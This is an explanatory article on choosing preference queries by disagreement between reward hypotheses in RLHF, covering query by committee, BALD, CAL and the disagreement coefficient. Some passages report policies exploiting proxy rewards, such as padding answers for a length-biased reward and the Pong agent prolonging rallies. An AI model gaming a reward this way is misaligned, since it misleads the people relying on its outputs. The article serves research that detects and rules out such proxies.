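# Choosing preference queries by disagreement to tell intended rewards from proxies

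## How can the same preference labels support different rewards?

Active preference learning is the study of which comparisons to show people when their judgements are used to train an AI system. In each preference query, a person says which of two responses or behaviours is better. Engineers use the answers to train a reward model, which scores responses to predict people's choices. They then train the system to earn high scores. Queries should be chosen carefully, partly because human answers take time and money, and partly because the same answers can fit several accounts of what people were rewarding. One of those accounts may rest on a proxy, a feature such as the length of an answer that goes along with the intended one in the data but is not what people want. An obvious remedy is to ask people about cases where the accounts disagree.

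The same problem arises in robotics. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a user who teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close it comes to a person nearby. The demonstration shows the robot how to treat a laptop on the table, but not how far to stay from the person. Instead of asking for another demonstration, the robot shows the user two movements that differ in that distance and asks which is better.

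### From comparisons to a trained policy

In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The engineers then train the policy, the model that produces the behaviour, by trial and error to raise its score under the reward model.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this procedure to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per query. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The three steps ran at the same time, so the contractors kept receiving clips of new behaviour to compare. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang,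 Wu and colleagues applied the procedure to the language model GPT-3 with 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own outputs. The data for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts. People preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original model with 175 billion.

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

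P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives each answer a hidden strength, which is e raised to the power of its reward. An answer's chance of being chosen is its share of the combined strength. A reward gap of 1 makes A about 2.7 times as strong as B, so A has about a 73% chance of being chosen. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Engineers adjust the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some errors however large the gap is.

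Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) merged the last two steps in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and the reward is implicit in how much more or less probable each answer has become than under the starting model. DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry formula to the same labels, so any ambiguity those labels leave about the reward remains.

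### A pool of 1,000 pairs

Suppose engineers choose their queries from a pool of 1,000 unlabelled pairs of answers. In every pair, one answer is more accurate than the other, and people always choose the more accurate one. The more accurate answer is longer in 950 pairs and shorter in the other 50.

A reward hypothesis is a candidate account of what people are rewarding that is consistent with the labels so far. There are two here. "Reward accuracy" gives the more accurate answer a lead of 3 points, and "reward length" gives the longer answer the same lead. For each of the 950 labels, the recorded choice had a probability of 95% under both hypotheses, so even all 950 together don't favour either one. For each of the 50 labels, the recorded choice had a probability of 95% under "reward accuracy" and 5% under "reward length", so a single label shifts the odds towards "reward accuracy" by a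 factor of about 20. These 50 labels come from separating pairs, which are pairs on which two reward hypotheses predict different choices.

The two pure hypotheses are special cases of a reward that gives a points to the more accurate answer and b points to the longer one. Under this reward, the more accurate answer leads by a + b on the 950 pairs and by a − b on the 50. Labels from the 950 can therefore determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 3 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 3, 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2, which penalises length. Which of these the reward model learns depends on something other than the labels, such as which feature a neural network picks up more easily.

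The difference between these rewards matters because the policy writes its own answers, which may not resemble those in the pool. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives a short accurate answer 80% of the time and a padded inaccurate one 20% of the time, and let β be 0.5. Under "reward length", the odds of the padded answer are multiplied by e^6, about 400, and its share rises from 20% to 99%. Under "reward accuracy", its share falls almost to zero. Longer answers in the pool tended to be more accurate, but padding is easy to produce, and training on "reward length" produces it even when it doesn't make answers more accurate.

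In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning with a length-biased reward raised the average answer length of the model Qwen3-8B on one benchmark from 1,171 tokens (word pieces) to 2,343. Rescaling the reward to discourage padding kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the model did not need longer answers to improve.

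The 950-to-50 split is more lopsided than real preference data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the rule "the longer answer wins" agreed with the labels in three preference datasets, and found 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1%. The longer answer therefore lost in many pairs, yet reward models fitted to those datasets still tracked length closely. The example covers only the simpler case, in which most labels are consistent with both hypotheses. Real reward models can also rely on a proxy that many labels contradict.

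### Which ambiguity does harm?

Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. If we add 10 points to the reward of every answer to one prompt, the gaps between those answers stay the same, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choices. The trained policy also stays the same, because every answer to that prompt gains the same factor e^(10/β), which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues state in two lemmas that rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

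*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when ambiguity about the reward is harmless. It does no harm if all the rewards that would generate the same data as the true one, even with unlimited data, lead to the same result in the engineers' intended use. For tasks that unfold over many steps, the paper shows that noisy comparisons of whole behaviours leave more of the reward undetermined than a single added constant. Suppose every state is assigned a number, called a potential, and each step's reward is increased by the discounted potential of the state reached minus the potential of the state left. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for the potential at the start. If all starting states share the same potential, every run's total reward shifts by the same amount,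 so no comparison between runs changes. The optimal policy does not change either.

Whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on how the reward is used. The constant for each prompt doesn't affect policy training, but an engineer who filters a dataset by comparing scores across prompts would be relying on differences that the preference labels don't determine. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still yield different policies if their rewards differ in scale, since tripling all rewards has the same effect as cutting β to a third.

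Confusing length with accuracy clearly fails the test because the two rewards call for different answers. A query can resolve this confusion if it asks somebody to label a pair that the two rewards rank differently, whereas no comparison of two answers to the same prompt could reveal the constant. If the two rewards had ranked all 1,000 pairs the same way, engineers would have had to write a pair that separated them.

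### Choosing which pairs to label

Labelling 1,000 pairs is inexpensive, but real pools can be far larger than any labelling budget. Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the pool-based version for comparisons, in which the learner selects pairs from an unlabelled set, obtains people's choices on them, refits the reward model and selects again. The score used to rank the candidate pairs is called the acquisition function. Active learning is usually compared with a random baseline, in which the same number of pairs are drawn at random from the same pool and labelled. In the example, a random draw has a one in twenty chance of picking a separating pair.

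A good acquisition function has to distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more labels would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because people's answers vary. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) treats this distinction as basic to the field.

Two queries can have the same average prediction even when only one of them separates the hypotheses. If two answers are equally accurate and equally long, both hypotheses assign them equal reward and predict an even split, and people may split evenly. In one of the 50 separating pairs, "reward accuracy" gives the shorter answer a 95% chance of being preferred and "reward length" gives it 5%, so the average is also 50%. A method that used only the average would rate the two queries as equally worthwhile, although a label on the second nearly settles which hypothesis is right and a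 label on the first provides no evidence either way. Merker and colleagues describe an exact counterpart for their robot, in which a query yields no information if the person attends only to the features in doubt and the two movements match on those features.

Detecting the difference requires more than one model. A committee is a set of models that all fit the labels so far and whose disagreement is used to choose the next query. Christiano and colleagues chose queries in roughly this way in 2017, using the variance of several reward models' predictions, and found that it made the results worse in some tasks.

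### Two measures of success

Whether a way of choosing queries saves labels depends on what the labels are for. One measure is the number of labels needed to reach a given average accuracy, the share of people's choices that the reward model predicts correctly. The other is the number needed to rule out a proxy. These two numbers are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely.

In the example, "reward length" predicts 95% of the choices in the pool, and about 95% on any test set with the same mix. An engineer whose target was 90% could stop before labeling any of the 50 pairs that separate the two rewards, and end up with a reward that trains the policy to pad its answers. Label noise makes the difference harder to see. If people mislabeled one pair in ten, "reward accuracy" would match 90% of their labels and "reward length" 86%, a four-point gap that is easy to miss among the other differences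 between two reward models. A method that went straight to the 50 separating pairs could rule out the length hypothesis quickly but do little for average accuracy, since a reward model also has to learn what an accurate answer looks like across many subjects, and 50 pairs cover few of them.

Judging the finished policy by overall preference does not remove the difficulty. Singhal and colleagues trained one policy on a learned reward model and another on a reward that measured only length, up to a target. They compared each with the starting model using a simulated labeller, a model that answers preference queries in place of people. On a question-answering dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward won 58% of its comparisons and the policy trained on the length reward won 56%. They acknowledge that the simulated labeller may favour length, which is another reason not to treat such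 win rates as evidence about proxies.

One way to test for a proxy is to vary it while keeping the intended feature fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer averaging 171 words and a verbose correct answer averaging 477. A reward model passed if it preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often in both forms. All five reward models tested failed. An older one favoured the verbose form, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to counter length bias, penalised it.

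Even a test of this kind can mislead if it uses only a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution, even with access to the true reward, can distinguish removing a bias from shifting it onto another feature or overcorrecting it. When they penalized length during training, the policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell, while its score on a multiple-choice test held steady.

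## How does disagreement between hypotheses pick the next question?

An engineer who had thought of both "reward accuracy" and "reward length" could search the 1,000 pairs for the 50 on which they conflict. Usually, nobody has a list of competing hypotheses. Many reward models fit the labels so far, and the engineer may not know how they differ. Query by committee instead draws a few of these models at random and asks people about pairs on which the models disagree.

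### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed the method for tasks with yes-or-no labels. For preferences, it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a committee at random from the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with all labels so far.
2. Look through unlabelled pairs for one on which half the committee predicts that people will choose A and half predicts B.
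3. Ask a person which is better.
4. Remove every hypothesis that predicted the other answer from the version space, whether or not it was on the committee.

A large committee serves as a representative sample of the version space. If half of its members predict A, about half of the version space does too, so either answer removes about half of the remaining hypotheses. Halving the possibilities yields one bit of information, the most a question with two possible answers can provide.

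Seung and colleagues illustrate this with the game of high-low. The learner must find a hidden number between 0 and 1 by picking numbers and asking whether each is above or below it. The version space is the interval where the hidden number could still lie. Asking about the midpoint each time halves that interval, so ten questions shrink it to about a thousandth. A learner that asks about random numbers soon wastes most of its questions on numbers outside the interval, where it already knows the answer. It needs about 2,000 questions to shrink the interval to an average length of a thousandth.

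Their other example is the perceptron, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and answers yes if the sum is positive. A reward made of weighted features, such as *a* points for accuracy and *b* points for length, predicts choices in a similar way, by favouring the answer with the higher sum. The perceptron's error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels with random examples, but exponentially with a committee. Seung and colleagues calculated the perceptron result with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics which is not a proof, and checked it against simulations.

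Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a committee of two. Their learner takes unlabelled examples one at a time, draws two hypotheses from the version space for each, and asks for the label only if the two disagree. It stops after a long enough run of examples without a disagreement. They proved that as the target error ε shrinks, the number of examples the learner inspects grows roughly as 1/ε, but the number of labels it needs grows only as log(1/ε). Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many unlabelled examples but only about twice as many labels.

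The proof compares the total information in the labels of all the examples with the total from the queried ones. As the learner's predictions improve, the label of a random example becomes less surprising, so the total information in the first m labels grows only as log m. If each query yields at least some fixed amount of information on average, the total from the queries grows at least in proportion to the number of queries. Since the queries are a subset of the examples, their total can't exceed the total for all the examples, so queries must become rarer. Rare queries mean that two hypotheses drawn from the version space seldom disagree. If the true rule is itself a random draw from that space, the chance that two draws disagree is also the chance that a single draw gives the wrong answer.

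This argument assumes that the labels contain no errors, that the true rule is among the hypotheses, and that the learner knows each hypothesis's starting probability to within a constant factor. It also requires the fixed minimum of information per query, which Freund and colleagues established for perceptrons when both the examples and the starting probabilities are close to uniform. For a simpler problem related to the perceptron, they found a minimum of 0.672 bits per query, regardless of the number of features. Other kinds of hypothesis may have no such minimum, and in the worst case choosing queries hardly reduces the number needed.

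Choosing queries only for the information they provide can also fail. Freund and colleagues show this with a game that has two hidden numbers, where half of the test questions concern each. A learner could keep halving the interval for one number, gaining a full bit each time, but learn nothing about the other, so its error would never fall below a fixed level. Query by committee avoids this problem because it takes examples as they come, so it keeps receiving examples about the neglected number, and the committee keeps disagreeing on them. An engineer who searches a pool for the most informative pairs loses this protection and could use the available queries on disagreements that hardly affect the trained policy.

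### Measuring disagreement when answers vary

People don't always choose the answer with the higher reward, so a single label can't eliminate a hypothesis. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, adapted query by committee to this situation. Almost every hypothesis remains possible after noisy labels, but some become much more probable than others, and they draw the committee according to those probabilities. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability it had given to that answer. (One could rank queries by how much weight an answer is expected to remove, a rule known as volume removal, but inconsistent answers cause problems for it.)

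The learner also needs a finer measure of disagreement than an even split. Suppose the committee has k members, and member i predicts that a person will choose A with probability p_i. Write p̄ for the average of these predictions and v for the share of members that put A above 50%. The entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for an even chance. Three common acquisition functions are then:

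Vote entropy = h(v)

Variance = (1/k) Σ (p_i − p̄)²

Mutual information = h(p̄) − (1/k) Σ h(p_i)

Vote entropy, the measure Argamon-Engelson and Dagan used, depends only on which answer each member favours. Variance also depends on how far apart the predictions are. Mutual information is the uncertainty of the committee as a whole minus the average uncertainty of its members, so it is high when the members are individually confident but contradict each other.

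Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) named this last rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They started from the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Computing that directly means updating the hypotheses for every possible answer to every candidate query, or 2,000 updates for a pool of 1,000 pairs. The formula above gives the same value using only the current committee's predictions.

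The subtraction removes aleatoric uncertainty and keeps epistemic uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between the members. If one member predicts 90% and another 10%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is about 0.47 bits, so an answer is expected to provide about 0.53 bits of information. If both members predict 50%, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each member's prediction, and the difference is zero.

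The three measures can rank the same pairs differently, as these two-member committees show:

| Predictions that A wins | Vote entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| 60% and 40% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 bits |
| 100% and 80% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 bits |
| 50% and 50% | tied votes | 0 | 0 bits |

If one committee member gives option A a 60% chance of being chosen and the other gives it 40%, vote entropy counts this as complete disagreement, although an answer would give little evidence about which member is right. If they instead give A 100% and 80%, vote entropy is zero, although a single choice of B would eliminate the first member. Variance is the same for both queries, while mutual information is almost four times as high for the second.

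Argamon-Engelson and Dagan counted votes because they wanted a classifier to give the right answer. In their example, a coin lands heads 55% of the time. A well-trained classifier always predicts heads and is wrong on 45% of flips, and more flips won't improve it. If every committee member puts the chance of heads between 55% and 60%, they all vote heads, so vote entropy is zero and the learner moves on to another coin.

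Reward models are different, because the policy is affected by the size of the reward gap between two answers as well as by which answer scores higher. Suppose "reward accuracy" gives 3 points to the more accurate answer, and a rival hypothesis gives 2 points for accuracy and 1 for length. On the 950 pairs where the more accurate answer is longer, both predict that people will choose it 95% of the time. On the other 50 pairs, the predictions are 95% and 73%. Both hypotheses favour the more accurate answer in every pair, so vote entropy is zero for all 1,000, yet a policy trained on the rival would earn a point for padding an accurate answer. Mutual information on those 50 pairs is about 0.07 bits, which is enough to pick them out but only a tenth of its value when the rival is "reward length". Partial reliance on a proxy is therefore much harder to detect than complete reliance, even with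 the right queries.

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with Gaussian processes, which keep a probability distribution over functions. For preferences, they gave each item a hidden score and made the probability of choosing one item over another depend on the difference between their scores. BALD did much better than random selection on classification data and on preference data that they had derived from numerical measurements. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy examples, two simpler methods did badly, one that used only the average prediction and query by committee with votes. The method that used only the average prediction did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those data contained little noise. Human preferences are noisy, so the artificial dataset is probably the better guide for them.

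They also derived a version of the formula for learners who care about only some of the unknowns, which averages over the others before measuring disagreement. An engineer could use it to choose queries about the weight on length while ignoring disagreements over what makes an answer about chemistry accurate. Plain BALD treats both disagreements as equally worth resolving, which may suit an engineer who wants good average accuracy but not one who wants to rule out a proxy.

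### How many labels does the example need?

If people always chose the answer with the higher reward, a label on any of the 50 separating pairs would decide between "reward accuracy" and "reward length". Freund and colleagues' committee of two finds such a pair without human help. If the two hypotheses are equally probable, the learner overlooks a separating pair half of the time because it draws the same hypothesis twice. On average it inspects 40 pairs but asks a person about only one.

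Random selection needs 20 labels on average to find a separating pair, because each draw has a one in twenty chance of hitting one. The chance that n draws all miss is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 draws. These figures assume the engineer draws with replacement, so the same pair can come up twice. Without replacement, the average is 19.6.

Noisy answers raise both numbers. Suppose that on separating pairs people choose the more accurate answer only 75% of the time, and that each hypothesis assigns a 75% chance to the answer it favours. Each label then multiplies the odds by 3 in favour of one hypothesis or the other. If the engineer stops when one hypothesis is three labels ahead, the odds are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which leaves a 1 in 28 chance of picking the wrong hypothesis.

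The engineer needs about 5.6 useful labels on average before stopping. The correct hypothesis gains a vote 75% of the time and loses one 25% of the time, so its lead grows by an average of half a vote per label. When the engineer stops, the lead is +3 with probability 27/28 and −3 with probability 1/28, which averages about 2.8. Dividing this by one half gives about 5.6 labels. Random selection needs 20 draws for each useful label, or about 111 in total. This calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. If everybody misjudges one confusing pair, asking about it again will not help, so the engineer should spread the queries over different separating pairs.

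The factor of 20 is the same with and without noise. Let q be the share of pairs in the pool that separate the hypotheses, and suppose that the hypotheses make identical predictions on all the others. Labels on those other pairs provide no evidence, so both methods need the same number of labels on separating pairs before they can stop. Targeted selection gets one with every query, while random selection needs 1/q queries on average for each. Random selection therefore needs 1/q times as many queries on average, whatever the noise or stopping rule. That is twice as many if half of the pairs separate the hypotheses and 100 times as many if one in a hundred does. If no pairs separate them, neither method can tell the hypotheses apart.

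By this rule, targeting helps least against crude proxies. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, the longer answer lost more than a third of the comparisons. If the labels are mostly right, targeting would reduce the number of labels needed to rule out "always prefer the longer answer" by a factor of less than three. A hundred random labels would expose that proxy anyway. The reduction is large when a proxy agrees with the intended reward almost everywhere.

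The rule covers two hypotheses that the learner already has. With more hypotheses, a good query can eliminate many at once. If the learner could always find a pair that split the remaining hypotheses in half, ten noiseless answers could single out one of 1,024, but the pool may not contain such pairs.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a finite list of hypotheses about which of several language models gives the best answers to a set of prompts. For each prompt, the method measures how similar the models' answers are, giving more weight to models that are still likely to be the best. It then asks an annotator for a reference answer to the prompt on which those models differ most. Across 23 datasets, this reduced the number of annotations needed to find the best model by up to 81.8% compared with the strongest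 alternative method. The task suits the method unusually well because one of the listed models must be the best of them, whereas a committee of reward models may not contain the intended reward, depending on how engineers build it.

### Disagreement in reinforcement learning

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, applied query by committee to comparisons of behaviour. Their learner draws two policies from those that fit the answers so far, runs both from the same starting state and measures how differently they behave. If the difference is large enough, it asks an expert to compare the two runs. On four standard control problems with a simulated expert, they found that active selection could be substantially more efficient than random selection. But their random queries came from policies drawn without regard to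 earlier answers, so the comparison combines the benefit of choosing queries well with the benefit of showing the expert more relevant behaviour. A random baseline that also drew from policies fitting the answers so far would have isolated the benefit of choosing queries well.

Christiano and colleagues followed this approach closely when they brought preference queries to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. They trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels. For every query they needed, they drew ten candidate pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and each model predicted which clip a person would choose. They sent people the pairs whose predictions varied most across the models. They called this rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to rank queries by the expected value of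 the information each would provide.

To test the rule, they ran ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system at a time. One ablation replaced the high-variance queries with random ones and kept the three reward models. They used 700 labels per run on the simulated robots and 5,500 on the Atari games, and averaged the results over five robot runs and three Atari runs. On some tasks, choosing queries by variance led to worse performance than choosing them at random. Human error can't explain this result, because the labels came from a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

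With so few runs, chance may account for some of the differences between tasks. Three predictions also give only a rough estimate of variance, and three networks trained on overlapping labels may make the same mistake. Drawing only ten candidates per query limits the rule further. If 5% of candidates are separating pairs, 1,000 candidates contain about 50 of them, so even a perfect ranking can fill only half of the 100 queries with separating pairs. The largest possible reduction in queries is then tenfold instead of twentyfold. Christiano and colleagues measured how well the policy performed its task, so the ablation doesn't show whether high-variance queries were better or worse at exposing a particular proxy.

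In another ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the queries at the start of training. The reward models then captured only part of the true reward, and policies exploited the gap. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. The early clips presumably contained few examples that distinguished "don't lose points" from "win the game". An acquisition function can only choose from the pairs in its pool, and new behaviour from the policy is one source of pairs that separate such hypotheses.

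Later results from control tasks are more favourable to disagreement, but the gains vary. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark for comparing query rules with simulated teachers, some of whom make mistakes, answer partly at random or pay most attention to the end of a clip. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used ensemble variance throughout, on the grounds that it had produced the best policies most reliably of the rules Lee and colleagues discuss.

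*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compared choosing queries by ensemble disagreement with choosing them at random on a simulated running robot. Disagreement did better with 25, 50 or 100 initial labels, and performed best with 50. The paper's explanation is that 25 labels are too few to make the ensemble's disagreements informative, while 100 are already enough to train a good reward model. If so, disagreement is most useful after the ensemble has learned something but before it has learned most of what it needs from random labels.

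*LEMUR* (2026) also used a simulated running robot. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a tenfold candidate pool brought only a modest gain over random selection. That rule ranked pairs by entropy, so it may have selected some near-ties that no label could settle. Clip length mattered much more than which clips the teacher saw. Christiano and colleagues had likewise found that each human comparison was more useful when the clips were longer.

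## How many labels can disagreement save in theory?

These uneven results don't show how much an ideal learner could save. With two hypotheses, the saving depends only on the share of pairs on which they disagree, but with many it also depends on how many hypotheses a single label can rule out. Learning theorists have worked this out most fully for a learner that requests a label for a pair whenever any two of the remaining hypotheses disagree on it.

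### Asking only where hypotheses disagree

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed this learner in 1994, and it takes the name CAL from their initials. As Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, describes it, CAL goes through unlabelled examples one at a time. For preference queries, it does the following with each pair:

1. Check whether any two hypotheses in the version space predict different choices.
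2. If they do, ask a person which answer is better, and remove every hypothesis that predicted the other one.
3. If they all agree, skip the pair, since the label is already known.

The pairs that trigger a question form the region of disagreement, which shrinks as hypotheses are ruled out. Step 3 is safe if the hypotheses include the intended reward and people never make mistakes, because the intended reward is then one of the hypotheses that agree.

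Hanneke reports that researchers call this approach "mellow". It never requests a label it could have inferred, but it doesn't look for especially informative pairs. If one hypothesis in a thousand disagrees with the rest, CAL requests a label, just as it would for an even split. A random committee of two would miss that pair 99.8% of the time. CAL therefore uses more labels to rule out unlikely hypotheses, but once it has inspected a pair, all the remaining hypotheses agree on it.

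In a simple example, each pair in the pool has one more detailed answer, which people prefer unless it is too many words longer than the other. If we order the pairs by the number of extra words in the more detailed answer, each hypothesis is a cut-off on a line. The region of disagreement lies between the largest excess that people have accepted and the smallest they have rejected.

Suppose the true cut-off is in the middle of the pool. After n pairs, about n/2 lie on each side of it. The next pair falls inside the region of disagreement only if it is closer to the cut-off than all the earlier pairs on its side, which happens with probability about 2/n. Adding up these probabilities over 2,000 pairs gives about 15, so CAL requests about 15 labels and narrows the region to about a thousandth of the pool. Random selection needs all 2,000 labels for the same result, and a learner that always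 queries the region's midpoint needs 10. To make the region ten times narrower, CAL has to inspect 20,000 pairs in total but needs only about five more labels.

### The disagreement coefficient

Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient in 2007 to predict when CAL saves this much. Define the distance between two hypotheses as the share of pairs on which they predict different choices. Take all the hypotheses within distance r of the best one, and measure the share of pairs on which at least two of them disagree. The coefficient θ is the largest ratio between that share and r:

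θ = max over r of (region of disagreement among hypotheses within r of the best) / r

Each hypothesis in the set differs from the best one on at most a share r of the pairs. The region combines all these differences, and the coefficient bounds how many times larger than r its share of the pairs can be. The coefficient is small if nearby hypotheses differ from the best one on mostly the same pairs, and large if each differs on its own pairs.

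For cut-offs on a line, a hypothesis is within distance r of the true cut-off if at most a fraction r of the pairs lie between the two. Such hypotheses can lie on either side of the true cut-off, so the region of disagreement covers a fraction 2r of the pairs, and the disagreement coefficient is 2.

Rewards that add up weighted features have a larger coefficient. The differences between a pair's two answers on each feature can be treated as an arrow, and so can the reward's weights. The reward favours one answer if the angle between the two arrows is below 90 degrees and the other if it is above. If the pairs' arrows point in all directions equally often, and a rival's weights are tilted by 1.8 degrees from the intended ones, the two rewards disagree on 1.8/180, or 1%, of the pairs.

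When the rivals are all the rewards tilted by up to 1.8 degrees in any direction, the coefficient depends on the number of features. With two features, at least one rival disagrees with the intended reward on 2% of pairs, which again gives a coefficient of 2. With 100 features, that share is about 25%, so the coefficient is about 25. A small tilt can reverse only pairs that are nearly tied under the intended reward. With more features, more pairs are nearly tied and there are more directions in which to tilt. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives the general result for this uniform case, which is that the coefficient grows in proportion to the square root of the number of features.

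### From the coefficient to a number of labels

CAL either requests or correctly infers the label of every pair it inspects, so after n pairs its version space is the same as if it had requested all n labels. A standard result based on the VC dimension d therefore applies. The VC dimension is the largest number of pairs on which the hypotheses can produce every possible combination of choices. It is 1 for cut-offs on a line, and equals the number of features for weighted sums. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, every hypothesis that fits the labels of n randomly drawn pairs has an error of at most about d/n.

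All the survivors therefore lie within d/n of the intended reward, and their region of disagreement covers at most θd/n of the pool. This is also the largest chance that CAL has to buy the next label. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m is about ln m, the total after m pairs comes to about

θ · d · ln m labels, where m is about d/ε for a target error of ε.

Random selection needs all d/ε labels. If θ doesn't grow as ε shrinks, the number CAL needs grows only with log(1/ε). For cut-offs, with θ = 2, d = 1 and m = 2,000, the formula gives 15 labels, which is consistent with the direct calculation.

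A moderate coefficient can still delay the benefit. With 100 features, θd is about 2,500, so the bound on the chance of a query stays at 100% for the first 2,500 pairs. For an error of 1%, CAL would request about 6,000 of 10,000 labels, a small saving. For an error of 0.01%, it would request about 17,500 of 1,000,000. These figures are rough, but they show that disagreement saves the largest share of labels when engineers need a very small error, as they do when a proxy fails on only a few pairs in ten thousand. Since only distances above the target error ε matter and the region can't exceed the whole pool, θ is effectively at most 1/ε. At that value, the bound no longer guarantees any saving.

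*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies the coefficient to reward learning. It uses the same d/ε result for random labels, which assumes that some hypothesis fits every label.

### One hundred proxies

Suppose the version space contains the intended reward and 100 proxies. Each proxy disagrees with the intended reward on a different 1% of the pairs, and together these 100 sets of pairs make up the whole pool. The disagreement coefficient is therefore 100, because proxies that each differ from the intended reward on only 1% of the pairs produce a region of disagreement covering 100% of them.

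Each label can now rule out only one proxy. If people label according to the intended reward, a label from the first slice eliminates the first proxy and leaves the other 99. Ruling out all 100 proxies therefore takes 100 noiseless labels, however the learner chooses its queries. If the pool had pairs that split the remaining hypotheses in half each time, seven labels would be enough to single out one of the 101 hypotheses.

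Random selection needs about 519 labels on average to sample all 100 slices. After it has sampled k slices, the chance that the next label comes from a new one is (100 − k)/100, so the average wait is 100/(100 − k) labels. Adding up these waits gives 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 519. CAL would inspect as many pairs on average but request only 100 labels.

Targeted selection saves a factor of five here, compared with a factor of 100 when there is a single proxy that fails on 1% of pairs. Every pair in this pool tests some proxy, so random selection wastes a label only when it tests a proxy it has already tested. If each slice shrinks to 0.01% of the pool and all the hypotheses agree on the remaining 99%, targeted selection still needs 100 labels, but random selection needs about 52,000. The coefficient is 100 in both pools. It bounds how many labels disagreement-based querying needs,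 but the saving also depends on how rare the separating pairs are.

An engineer needs these 100 labels only to rule out every proxy, since each hypothesis already predicts at least 99% of people's choices.

Identifying a proxy that people are actually rewarding takes fewer labels. If they are rewarding proxy 37, the first label from slice 37 contradicts the intended reward and every other proxy, leaving only proxy 37. A learner that goes through the slices in random order needs about 50 labels on average to reach that slice. The number of labels needed thus depends on which hypothesis is true, and Hanneke stresses that the theory has to allow for this.

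He also distinguishes the labels needed to find a good hypothesis from those needed to verify that it is good. A learner that started by guessing the intended reward would be right from the outset but couldn't know it. He proves that when labels contain no errors and the VC dimension is finite, any method of learning from random labels can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels to find a good hypothesis, for every nontrivial target and pool. But an engineer who wants to rule out proxies needs verification, and in some cases no choice of queries verifies a hypothesis with fewer labels than random selection.

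An engineer might get round the limit by writing new pairs. A pair whose worse answer was longer, more flattering and better formatted could test three proxies at once, and a person who chose the better answer would eliminate all three. In *Agnostic Active Learning*, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) warn that hired people have difficulty labelling artificial examples. This is probably less of a problem for text, because a language model can write fluent examples to order.

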